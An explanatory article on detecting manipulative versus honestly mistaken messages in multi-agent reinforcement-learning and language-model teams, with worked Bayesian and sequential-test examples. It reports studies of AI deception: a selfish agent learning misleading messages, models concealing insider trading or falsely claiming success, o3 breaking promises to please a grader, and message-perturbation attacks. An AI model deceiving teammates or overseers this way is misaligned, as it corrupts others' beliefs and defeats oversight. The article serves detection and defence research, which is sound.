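# Telling Manipulative Messages from Honest Errors in Multi-Agent Learning

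## Senders, receivers and the ways a message can be wrong

Suppose one warehouse robot tells another that a corridor is clear when it is blocked, and the second robot drives in and gets stuck. The first robot's camera may have been dirty, or its message may have been true when sent but out of date when it arrived. The first robot may also have received a higher reward for keeping its teammate stuck, or somebody may have altered the message in transit. The message is the same in every case, but how far the second robot should rely on the next one depends on the cause.

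The robot that transmits a message is the sender, and the robot that decides how much to rely on it is the receiver. An honest noisy sender tries to report what it knows and gets it wrong. A manipulative sender chooses its messages for their effect on the receiver, whether or not they are true. Telling the two apart is a problem wherever learning agents work in teams, including teams of robots, traffic lights or language models.

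### Why agents learn to send messages

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed) to increase that reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners into one environment, and each usually observes only part of it. If *h* is everything an agent has observed and done so far, its policy gives a probability π(*a* | *h*) to each action *a*. When teammates can send the agent messages *m*, the policy becomes π(*a* | *h*, *m*), and a wrong message does harm by changing these probabilities.

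A team's success can depend on communication. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) had four agents chase two moving prey on a seven-by-seven grid. A catch takes at least two agents, and the whole team receives a penalty when one tries alone. The agents could manage without messages when the penalty was mild, but not when it was harsher, and then only two of the four communication methods compared succeeded. They also trained two agents to pass through a corridor that fits one at a time. In a successful run, each agent sent a distinct message at each step, and one waited while the other crossed.

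The agents develop their own vocabulary for that exchange during training. The sender's neural network outputs a short list of numbers (ten, in this case), the receiver's network takes the list as input, and training adjusts both networks. According to *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a common technique passes the training signal from the receiver back through the message to the sender. A message therefore comes to mean whatever helped increase the reward during training.

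In most of this work, the team shares one reward, so a sender gains when its receiver is well informed. When rewards are private, the sender does not necessarily gain. Chen and colleagues' survey includes competitive and mixed-motive settings, in which agents may share some goals and compete over others, and a sender can benefit from misinforming its receiver.

### Vectors and sentences

A latent message is a learned list of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance by people. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, point out that such a message goes straight into the receiver's policy, which leaves the receiver little basis for telling a manipulated message from an authentic one. The receiver has only the vector and whatever it can infer about which vectors would make sense at that moment.

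Language-model agents mostly exchange ordinary text. A person can read the exchange afterwards, and a receiving agent can ask for reasons or check a claim against a document. These checks help a good deal, although a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. The difference between the two kinds of agent is also shrinking. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen methods by which language-model agents pass each other internal vectors instead of text. By Liu's estimate, one token (a word or piece of a word) carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a single internal vector has a raw capacity above 40,000 bits. The larger figure measures storage and is a poor guide to how much a receiver can use, but it still leaves plenty of room for content that no person will ever read.

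### How an honest sender gets it wrong

The simplest cause of a wrong message is a bad sensor, and the next simplest is a faulty channel. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes three simulated channel faults from earlier work: messages are lost with some probability, pick up random noise, or are jumbled so that the receiver gets only the sum of everyone's messages and cannot separate them. Messages can also arrive late, so a receiver may be acting on what its teammates knew several steps ago.

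As Hu and colleagues note, each packet in a real digital network normally carries an error-detecting code, and the receiving equipment discards any packet that fails the check. Random interference can therefore delete "the corridor is blocked", but it will hardly ever turn "blocked" into "clear". If a valid packet contains wrong content, either the sender put it there or somebody changed it on purpose and fixed the code to match. Losses still do harm, because many receivers keep using the last message they got. When 90 percent of packets are lost independently, a run of losses lasts ten steps on average, which can be long enough for a corridor to fill up.

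A sender can also have good sensors and a good channel but believe something false. In language models, this error can take the form of hallucination, which means stating something plausible that the evidence does not support. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) distinguishes several types of hallucination in agents. In a planning hallucination, the agent invents a premise while working out what to do. For example, a robot controller might assume that a corridor is empty. In a perception hallucination, the agent calls the right tool but misreads, omits or distorts the result. The controller might query the camera correctly, then misreport what came back.

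It is less settled what happens to such an error once other agents pick it up. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments in which each language model in a chain revised its predecessors' answers. In chains of three, the hallucination score (zero is best, one is worst) fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed unsupported claims but lost a little correct material. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) focuses more on the opposite effect, in which agents repeat and endorse one agent's false claim until the group agrees on it. These findings are compatible, because a chain of revisers works differently from a group that treats agreement as evidence, and in the second paper the outcome depends on who talks to whom and how much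 they trust each other. Either way, a receiver may hear the same false claim from several honest senders who all got it from a single source.

### How a hostile message arises

Manipulative messages can arise without an outside attacker. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a cooperative team to communicate. They then fixed the team's policies and replaced one member with an agent trained to maximise only its own reward, with no explicit objective of harming the others. On tasks such as covering an area or finding paths through it, this agent learned messages that steered its teammates to its own advantage, and it significantly outperformed the cooperative team. Blumenkamp and Prorok found that this happens when agents draw rewards from a finite pool or compete for the same resource, as when two robots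 need the same corridor.

A hijacked agent is the more familiar threat. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack in which the compromised agent acts as before and still computes the message it would normally have sent, but a second network adds a disturbance to that message. The second network is trained to lower the whole team's reward, with a penalty for moving the message far from the original, so it learns to do damage with small changes.

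An honest sender's message may also be altered in transit. A receiver that blames the sender for the resulting hostile message cuts off a good source. *A Unified Attack Detection Strategy for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a procedure that checks the channel first and judges the sender only if the channel passes. If the channel fails, the procedure marks the sender's status as unclear, which seems right, though unsatisfying.

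Adversaries have more ways to attack teams of language models. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works, distinguish four positions for an adversary: outside the system, controlling content that the agents read; at the user's keyboard; inside the team as a member; or in the shared infrastructure, such as the router or the common memory. They cite cases where an attacker's content passes through honest specialists to an agent with privileged tools, so the last sender means no harm. They also cite cases where truthful reports lead a group to a false belief, so checking each message for truth will not catch everything.

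### Byzantine agents

Much of the technical literature calls all of these senders Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for an agent that may behave arbitrarily, whether through malfunction or hostile control. The term is meant to cover any cause. If a system can survive arbitrary behaviour from a few members, its designers need not ask why those members misbehave.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, distinguish faulty agents from adversarial ones. Faulty agents follow the protocol but give wrong answers because of internal errors, limited ability or uncertainty. Adversarial agents do not follow the protocol, and may for instance tell different neighbours different things. Lee and colleagues state that the other agents cannot tell the two apart, and their defence does not separate them. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers for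 correctness and drops a limited number of those that score below its own.

Their experiments still show why the distinction matters. Each team had seven language-model agents: four strong, two weak but honest, and one adversary that always claimed full confidence. The weak agents counted as Byzantine. On mathematics problems, they began with 22 to 26 percent of answers right and finished with 26 to 38 percent, depending on the network. A faulty agent can improve when it hears from good teammates, but there is no reason to expect this of an adversary. Permanently expelling every Byzantine agent would lose that improvement.

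### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A detector is a procedure that gives each sender or message a suspicion score, a number that rises with the evidence against it. The detector flags whatever scores above a chosen threshold. A flagged manipulator is a hit and an unflagged one is a miss. A flagged honest sender is a false alarm. Here is an invented example with 100 senders, ten of them manipulative:

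| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 8 (hits) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Honest | 9 (false alarms) | 81 (correctly passed) | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The detector catches 80 percent of the manipulators and flags only 10 percent of the honest senders. Yet more than half of the senders it flags are honest, because honest senders far outnumber manipulators. A higher threshold might flag seven senders, five of them manipulative and two honest. This would reduce false alarms but miss more manipulators, so the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

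Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) to judge a detector's scores without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random bad sender above a random good one. The table allows 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the detector scores the bad sender higher in 810 of them, its AUC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

A detector with a high AUC can still make a fair number of mistakes. In *BARD-MARL*, Murimi (2026) tested detectors on simulated grids of traffic lights, where each light is an agent. With 100 agents, ten of them compromised and working together, the best reported AUC was 0.982. On a 25-agent grid, the best AUC against the same attack was 0.917. In the 100-agent test, Murimi told the detector how many bad agents to look for, so it flagged exactly ten. Based on the reported accuracy, about eight of those flags were right and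 two were wrong. Outside a simulation, nobody supplies the number of bad agents, and Murimi leaves the choice of threshold to future work.

### Abnormal is not the same as manipulative

Separating abnormal messages from normal ones is one task. Separating error from manipulation is another, and many detectors attempt only the first.

One of the four "attacks" in Murimi's study injects random noise into an agent's sensor readings. A broken sensor does the same thing, so the agent is an honest noisy sender, but the study counts it as Byzantine and gives a detector credit for flagging it. (None of the methods did this well; the best averaged 0.607.) Xue and colleagues train their detector on messages labeled as malicious or not, and all the non-malicious messages are clean. Because the data has no class for honest errors, the results on it cannot show how the detector would treat one. The survey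 by Liu and colleagues does separate adversarial from non-adversarial message disturbances. It also describes a filter, ADMAC, that gives each incoming message a single reliability weight and lowers that weight for both random noise and deliberate attacks.

That is sensible for the immediate decision, because a robot about to enter a corridor only needs to know whether to believe the message. The reason a message is wrong matters for what to do next. If the sender's camera is dirty, the camera needs cleaning, but the sender's reports on everything else may be fine. A manipulative sender may be accurate for weeks and then wrong on the one occasion when it matters.

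The usual scores can completely hide a detector's inability to tell a manipulator from a broken sensor. In the example of 100 senders, if 15 of the 90 honest ones have faulty sensors, a detector could rank all 25 abnormal senders above all 75 normal ones but order the 25 at random. Its AUC on the manipulators and faulty senders alone would be 0.5, no better than chance. Its AUC on all 100 senders would be 82.5/90, or about 0.92, because each manipulator outranks all 75 normal senders and, on average, half of the 15 faulty ones. A reader who saw only the second score would think the problem nearly solved.

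Some systems attempt the second task. *PropGuard* (2026), a safeguard for language-model teams, has a model diagnose suspicious agents, with instructions not to count an agent as compromised if that agent shows "genuine uncertainty" or weighs several views without pushing a particular wrong answer. The model must also judge whether the trouble started with the agent itself, a message it received or a corrupted tool, so an agent that was merely misled can get a different diagnosis from the one that misled it. But one listed sign of manipulation is asserting an answer without evidence, which an honest model also does when it hallucinates, and a manipulator can feign uncertainty by writing in a hesitant tone.

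## What makes a false message manipulative

Manipulative and helpful senders both choose messages for their effect on the receiver. A helpful sender, for example, reports a blocked corridor so that its teammate will stay out. The two senders differ in what they believe and intend, but these terms are awkward to apply to a neural network. One way to avoid this problem is to define belief and intention by how an agent would behave under different circumstances, which doesn't require finding either inside the network.

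*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of this kind, which Ward developed earlier with other colleagues. The definition applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver has a false belief about the proposition, and the sender does not believe the proposition.

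### Belief, intention and falsehood in a war game

In the main example, the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the sender knows which. The sender defends or retreats, and the receiver sees this move before deciding whether to attack. The receiver gets 1 for attacking a weak sender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 2 if the receiver doesn't attack, plus 1 for making the move its type prefers, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak.

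In equilibrium, the sender always defends, and the receiver attacks only a sender that retreats. Neither gains by changing its policy alone. The defence misleads the receiver in one game out of ten, but the receiver is still better off not attacking a defender, because nine out of ten defenders are strong.

Under the definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would act differently after observing that the proposition is false. Suppose the sender in a game is weak, and the receiver holds back, as it would if it had seen that the sender was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the sender was weak. The receiver therefore falsely believes that the sender is strong.

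An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for preferring one policy to another. To check, suppose the outcome were guaranteed and ask whether the agent would then accept the other policy. Here the other policy is the honest one, under which a weak sender retreats. A weak sender's payoffs are as follows:

| Weak sender's move | Receiver attacks only after a retreat | Receiver never attacks |
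|---|---|---|
| Defend (bluff) | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat (honest) | 1 | 3 |

Bluffing gives the sender a higher reward only when the receiver punishes retreat by attacking. If the receiver were never going to attack, the sender would not bluff, so its reason for bluffing was to prevent the attack.

The last condition is that the sender does not itself believe that it is strong. This holds because the sender defends whether it is strong or weak, so it does not count as believing that it is strong. Oddly, by the same test it does not believe that it is weak either, even though it has observed its own type. The definition requires only that the sender not believe the false claim, so it also covers a sender that does not care what is true.

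Sahbane and colleagues then tried to train senders that do not deceive. One method cut the link between the sender's move and the receiver's decision during training, and in the war game this produced the honest policy. In a second game, the sender knows a number and the receiver bets on it. The sender usually gains when the bet is right, but in one round out of ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. With the link cut, the sender could not gain anything and learned nothing. Another method tested each candidate policy against the definition and rejected only the deceptive ones. With this method, the sender learned to report the number honestly. A ban on influencing the receiver would also rule out teaching and coordination, so the definition needs its conditions about belief.

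### Definitions for language-model agents

Language-model agents seldom come with a payoff table. For these agents, *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as misrepresenting the actual situation, through false or misleading statements or actions, in pursuit of the agent's objectives. The benchmark gives the agent the relevant facts. For example, a tool might report that a file does not exist, and a judge model then checks whether the agent claims to have downloaded it anyway.

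This rules out ignorance, but an agent can still misread a tool's output, which is the perception hallucination described in the previous section. To help separate misreading from manipulation, each of the benchmark's 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and a version with the same facts that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to cheat, or a conflict between goals. On long tasks, GPT 5.6-Sol misrepresented the situation in 1.5 percent of neutral runs and 47.8 percent of runs with one of these additions. Misreading alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase, although pressure might make an agent careless as well as dishonest.

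The benchmark does not directly check whether the agent was trying to make someone else believe something. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) suggests that agents may report success after a failed tool call because training favours fluent, complete-looking answers and the failure notice is easy to overlook. This would not require an explicit objective to deceive. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) deliberately leaves out intention and counts as deception any signal that gives the receiver a false belief and leads to actions that benefit the system. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates behavioural from strategic deception, and places promises that the model does not intend to keep only in the strategic category.

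The broader definitions are reasonable for counting harm but work less well for telling manipulative senders from mistaken ones. A robot with an out-of-date map might wrongly report that a corridor is blocked and, by luck, end up with the corridor to itself. It has caused a false belief and gained from it, but the remedy is to update its map, and there is no reason to distrust its next message about something else.

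### The counterfactual test

The payoff table above contains a test that would show this robot isn't manipulative. We change how the receiver reacts and see whether the sender changes its message. Let *x* be what the sender has observed and *r* the receiver's rule for reacting to messages. The sender then sends each message *m* with probability P(*m* | *x*, *r*). If its errors are noise, P(*m* | *x*, *r*) = P(*m* | *x*, *r′*) for any other rule *r′*. For example, a dirty lens causes the same errors whether or not the receiver listens. If the sender is manipulating the receiver, there is some *r′* under which it would send something else.

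The idea applies to more than messages. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not change shape for a wider pipe, so it is not trying to block anything. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that it follows from Ward's definition that an agent cannot intend an outcome it has no power to influence.

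The test needs one refinement, because honest senders also adapt their messages to the receiver. For example, a helpful robot stops mentioning a blockage once its teammate knows about it. An honest sender's error should stay the same, where the error is the gap between what the sender observed and what its message would lead the receiver to believe. Some cases are still awkward, such as a robot that exaggerates a danger to a teammate that ignores mild warnings, which is manipulation for a good purpose.

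Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may understand what its owner will think, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. The second explanation looks more likely if it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, would stop against an opponent who never folds. Smith and colleagues call the learned whining conditioned deception and the poker player's bluffing complex or tactical deception, and they think it is hard to tell which one a language model is using.

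Two experiments in 2026 applied versions of the test to language models. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, had models play a trading agent that had used an insider tip, then asked whether the agent had received non-public information. In one version, the manager who would receive the report already knew about the tip. When the manager did not know, the preference for concealment was on average 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in another. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones, so a tester who used only negative framing might have cleared both models.

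Shkolnikov also shows that a transcript alone can mislead. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would trade and then deny it, and the transcript would look like fraud even though nothing about the listener affected the result. Real language models are similar in that they usually pick each word partly at random. In Shkolnikov's tests, models sometimes gave a false answer while assigning the true one a higher probability.

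The other experiment, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), changed what a model believed about its audience, an automatic grader. The researchers took a late version of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training and trained two copies of it on documents with opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to get the work done. The copy that believed the grader rewarded finished work broke the promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the copy that believed it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version of the model, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The researchers planted these beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. A sender might likewise recognise the counterfactual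 test if a receiver ran it openly.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning add a further complication because their policies normally stop changing once training ends, so they will keep sending the same messages even if the messages no longer work. Kenton and colleagues compare this to a thermostat, which will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They therefore count the policy together with its training process as the agent. For a learned message, the question is then whether training would have produced a different message if the receivers had reacted differently.

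### One selfish agent among cooperators

Blumenkamp and Prorok's 2020 experiment can give a fairly direct answer to what makes a false message manipulative. Designers had usually trained agents with private rewards as separate learning systems, so no training signal could pass from a receiver back to a sender. Blumenkamp and Prorok gave each agent its own reward but kept a common channel. Each agent turned what it saw into a vector and sent that vector to nearby agents, which combined the vectors they received and passed the results on.

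The experiments used three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents explored a 24-by-24 grid with obstacles in 40 percent of the cells, and an agent earned a reward of 1 for entering a cell that no agent had visited. The second task, a split version of coverage, rewarded agents only for cells in the right half of the map, which they reached through a single gap. In the path planning task, sixteen agents in a small warehouse each earned a reward of 1 for every time step spent at their own goal, and no two agents could occupy the same cell.

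With the cooperative team's policies fixed, Blumenkamp and Prorok ran the self-interested agent once with the ability to send messages and once without. This second version matters because a selfish agent could also gain simply by moving selfishly. The average returns per agent were:

| Task | Original team | Team with silent selfish agent | Team with talking selfish agent | Selfish agent, silent | Selfish agent, talking |
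|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 103.7 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 37.7 |

Sending messages raised the selfish agent's return by 128, 229 and 112 percent in the three tasks. The last figure, for path planning, is rough because the silent agent's return varied enormously between episodes. In all three tasks, teammates lost far more when the selfish agent sent messages than when it was silent.

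Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network, an interpreter, to take a cooperative agent's message vector and reconstruct what the agent had seen. They then applied it to the selfish agent's messages. In a coverage example, the reconstruction scored 0.82 for a cooperative agent and 0.29 for the selfish one, where 1 is perfect. In path planning, the scores were 1.00 and 0.32, and the selfish agent's messages pointed to a false goal.

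The receivers had not changed, so they would still read the selfish agent's vectors in the team's old code even if a low score meant only that the agent had developed a private one. A second interpreter, trained on what each receiver had after combining its incoming messages, showed that the receivers' information about which cells the team had covered was also wrong. In one example, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.38 once the selfish agent could send messages.

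The evidence on intention comes from a control experiment by Blumenkamp and Prorok. They put the selfish agent alone in one half of a divided map, where it could still communicate with the others but had nothing to gain from misleading them. Messages then made no difference to any agent's return, and no adversarial communication appeared. The learning method was the same, so the deceptive messages in the shared map depended on the sender benefiting from the receivers' reactions.

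The cooperative team then resumed training with the selfish agent present. The team recovered most or all of its loss, and the selfish agent's returns fell to 32.9, 10.4 and 5.6, below what it had earned without any messages. However, the team had to lose to the selfish agent before it learned this protection, and it had adapted only to that particular agent.

### Hard cases

An honest robot whose range sensor always reads two metres too long will regularly send false messages, and these may even push the receiver in a direction that suits the robot. If the receiver starts subtracting two metres, the robot's reports stay the same and the problem disappears. A manipulator that wanted the receiver to be two metres off would respond by adding four. It can do so only if it can learn of the correction and adapt, so a manipulator with a fixed policy is as easy to correct as a bad sensor.

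*Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, 2018) describes two kinds of malicious labeller among people paid to label data. Both work out the right answer and then change it, the first kind intentionally and the second because they misunderstood the task. The paper's method treats the two alike. It uses items with known answers to measure *p*, the share a labeller gets right, and *E*, the entropy (unpredictability) of whether the labeller is right, and gives the labeller a score of (2*p* − 1)(1 − *E*). With *E* measured in bits, someone who is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.64, someone who guesses scores 0, and someone who is wrong 95 percent of the time scores −0.64. The method largely ignores the guesser and reverses the answers of the labeller who is usually wrong, which makes them as useful as those of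 the labeller who is usually right. No statistic on the existing labels could distinguish a confused labeller from a saboteur who behaves identically. Explaining the instructions again might, since only the confused labeller has a reason to improve.

Whether a hijacked agent's false message is manipulative depends on whether the hijacker counts as part of the sender. Shkolnikov compares a model following a deceptive prompt to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. The agent and its hijacker together form a manipulative sender, and the receiver should treat the agent as manipulative while the hijacker controls it. Once the hijacker is gone, the agent's earlier record becomes relevant again.

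A true message can also be manipulative. A robot might list three clear corridors and leave out a fourth, the shortest, because it wants that one for itself. Each statement is true, but the receiver comes to believe there are only three. The structural-causal-game definition covers this case because it concerns the receiver's belief, not the wording of the message. It even applies when the message is not a sentence, as in the war game. An honest robot may also leave things out, to keep its message short. To distinguish the two cases, we can check whether the robot would mention the fourth corridor to a teammate that was not competing for it.

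Language models seem to favor this sort of evasion, at least in games. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a few hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players without getting caught. When the impostors deceived, they mostly made vague or hedged statements and rarely told outright falsehoods. The players were all copies of Llama 3.2, which is far weaker than current models, so stronger agents may well tell outright lies more often.

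Some harmful messages create doubt without creating a specific false belief. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a group of language-model agents pieces together a fact from separate observations. One key witness is honest in one condition and deceptive in the other, while a second witness gives the same true testimony in both. The deceptive witness harms the group partly by drawing members to a wrong answer and partly by making them more uncertain. A receiver that is only uncertain has no false belief, so the strict definition doesn't cover this second effect. "Manipulative" should include it, because the sender still chose its message for its effect on the receiver.

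In the reverse case, the sender believes its own falsehood. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one otherwise ordinary agent receives a false passage as extra information and then joins a debate. That agent may mislead everyone without deceiving them. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), fabricators plant false claims, and honest agents may accept, remember and republish them. The claims can survive after the fabricators withdraw, so the deception may continue even though no remaining agent intends to deceive.

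It can be hard to tell what such an agent believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was a different model, Qwen, they had great difficulty persuading it otherwise, and they concluded that the instruction had probably changed its belief about itself. In other role-play scenarios, Gemini dropped the role as soon as they told it that it could stop. If an attacker can plant a false belief that an agent actually holds, the agent will pass it on sincerely, and even a probe that reads the agent's beliefs from its internal activity would find no mismatch between what it believes and what it says.

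### Whether the receiver should care about intent

In the Byzantine fault model, the receiver can ignore the sender's intent. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, modelled faulty computer components as traitorous generals who send conflicting messages. They proved that, with only oral messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement if and only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. This guarantee holds whether false messages are deliberate or mistaken, so a traitor gains nothing by disguising its lies as honest errors.

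The drawback is that every agent that makes honest errors uses up part of the protection. In the experiments described earlier with four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, Lee and colleagues set their filter to allow for three bad agents, although an allowance of one would have covered the adversary alone. With an allowance of three, each agent could discard up to three of its neighbours' answers, and the network needed enough links to work without them.

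Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues divide the misbehaving members of a system by motive in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*. Byzantine members are broken, misconfigured or malicious, and rational ones deviate because it benefits them. This division is useful because changing the rewards can make a rational member behave but won't affect a broken one. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that developers can measure flattery in language models and train it away, but that a model that deceives strategically might work against the measurements.

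Another reason to care is statistical. If nine honest robots estimate a distance with independent errors of about three metres each, their average is off by only about one metre. If a tenth robot reports 100 metres too many, the average moves by roughly ten metres, and that robot can choose its report to produce any shift it wants. Averaging therefore works well against noise but poorly against manipulation. A median would limit the damage without anyone knowing why the tenth report is wrong, which supports the Byzantine side.

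Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi can safely reverse a saboteur's labels because they combine the answers after all the labelling is finished. Recalibration is more dangerous in a team that works together for months, because the sender can watch what the receiver does with its messages. A saboteur that notices the reversal can start telling the truth, and the receiver will then turn each true report into a false one. Giving the saboteur's messages no weight prevents this, but doing the same to the labeller who misread the instructions would discard answers that, once reversed, are right 95 percent of the time.

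## How evidence about a sender adds up

A receiver usually has only a record of the sender's messages and of which ones were right. It can seldom rerun an interaction to see whether the sender would have told a different listener something else. How much it can learn from the record depends on what else it recorded.

Two hypothetical senders answer yes-or-no questions. The honest one is right 80 percent of the time on every kind of question. The manipulator is right 90 percent of the time on routine questions and 40 percent of the time on important ones, where it gains from a wrong answer. A fifth of the questions are important, so the manipulator's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, the same as the honest sender's.

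### What one message is worth

Suppose that 10 senders in every 1,000 are manipulators. The odds that a randomly chosen sender is one of them are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a new observation:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | manipulator) / P(observation | honest)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 is evidence of manipulation, a ratio below 1 is evidence of honesty, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing.

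The manipulator gets an important question wrong with probability 0.6 and the honest sender with probability 0.2, so the likelihood ratio of such an error is 3. One error raises the odds of manipulation from 1:99 to 3:99, or from a probability of 1 percent to just under 3 percent. The sender is still almost certainly honest, because honest senders also get one important question in five wrong and there are far more of them. Manipulation becomes more likely than not only after five such errors in a row.

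A single message can be enough to identify a manipulator only if an honest sender would hardly ever send it. For example, a robot might tell two neighbours opposite things about the same corridor at the same moment. If honest robots did this once in 10,000 messages and manipulators once in ten, the likelihood ratio would be 1,000. Ordinary false statements are much weaker evidence.

For independent messages, the likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) checks language models' reasoning about other players by comparing the change in a model's log-odds with the log-likelihood ratio of what the model has just seen. Under Bayes' rule, the two should be equal. This comparison measures only consistency, so a model could score well while using the wrong error rates.

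### Why counting errors fails

Suppose the receiver records only whether each answer was right. Both senders make an error with probability 0.2, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.2 = 1 for an error and 0.8/0.8 = 1 for a correct answer. After a thousand messages the odds are still 1 to 99. If the questions arrive independently, streaks and the timing of errors don't help either, because both senders produce right and wrong answers in statistically identical patterns.

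Trust scores based on such counts have the same weakness. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), language-model agents play a coordination game, and each speaker's weight is the share of its past reports that matched the outcome of the round. The honest sender and the manipulator would both end up with a weight near 0.8. The paper warns against reading these weights as direct measurements of truthfulness.

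The receiver can separate the two senders if it also records which questions were important:

| Question | Answer | Probability from manipulator | Probability from honest sender | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Important | Right | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Routine | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Routine | Right | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 |

The manipulator here takes more care with routine questions than the honest sender does, so an error on a routine question is evidence of honesty, and each correct answer slightly raises the suspicion that the sender is manipulative.

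Two records of ten messages, each with two important questions and three errors, can differ greatly as evidence of manipulation. If the sender got both important questions and one routine question wrong, the combined ratio is 3² × 0.5 × 1.125⁷, or about 10.3. If all three errors were on routine questions, the ratio is 0.5² × 0.5³ × 1.125⁵, or about 0.056. The first ratio, which favors manipulation, is over 180 times the second.

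The receiver has to label a question as important before it learns whether the answer was right. If it waits, it will tend to label a question as important because a wrong answer did damage, and honest senders will then seem to fail mostly on important questions.

### Wald's test

During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs, and the standard method fixed the number of test firings in advance. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how a Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer long before the firings were over. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem, so they took it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) presented a test that can stop after any observation.

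Applied to a sender, the test multiplies the likelihood ratios together as the messages come in. The receiver flags the sender if the product reaches an upper threshold *A*, clears it if the product falls to a lower threshold *B*, and otherwise waits for another message. If α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm and β that of a miss, Wald's thresholds are

*A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α).

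For 1 percent false alarms and 5 percent misses, *A* is 95 and *B* is about 0.05.

The upper threshold limits how often honest senders are flagged, because every record that reaches it is at least 95 times as probable from a manipulator as from an honest sender. Summed over all such records, the probability of flagging a manipulator must be at least 95 times the probability of flagging an honest sender. Since the probability of flagging a manipulator can't exceed 1, the probability of flagging an honest sender can't exceed 1/95, or about 1.05 percent, however often the receiver checks the total. *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* notes that setting the thresholds doesn't require working out how the likelihood ratio is distributed for honest senders.

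The average evidence per message determines how long the test takes. For the manipulator it is

0.2 × (0.6 ln 3 + 0.4 ln 0.5) + 0.8 × (0.1 ln 0.5 + 0.9 ln 1.125) ≈ 0.106 nats.

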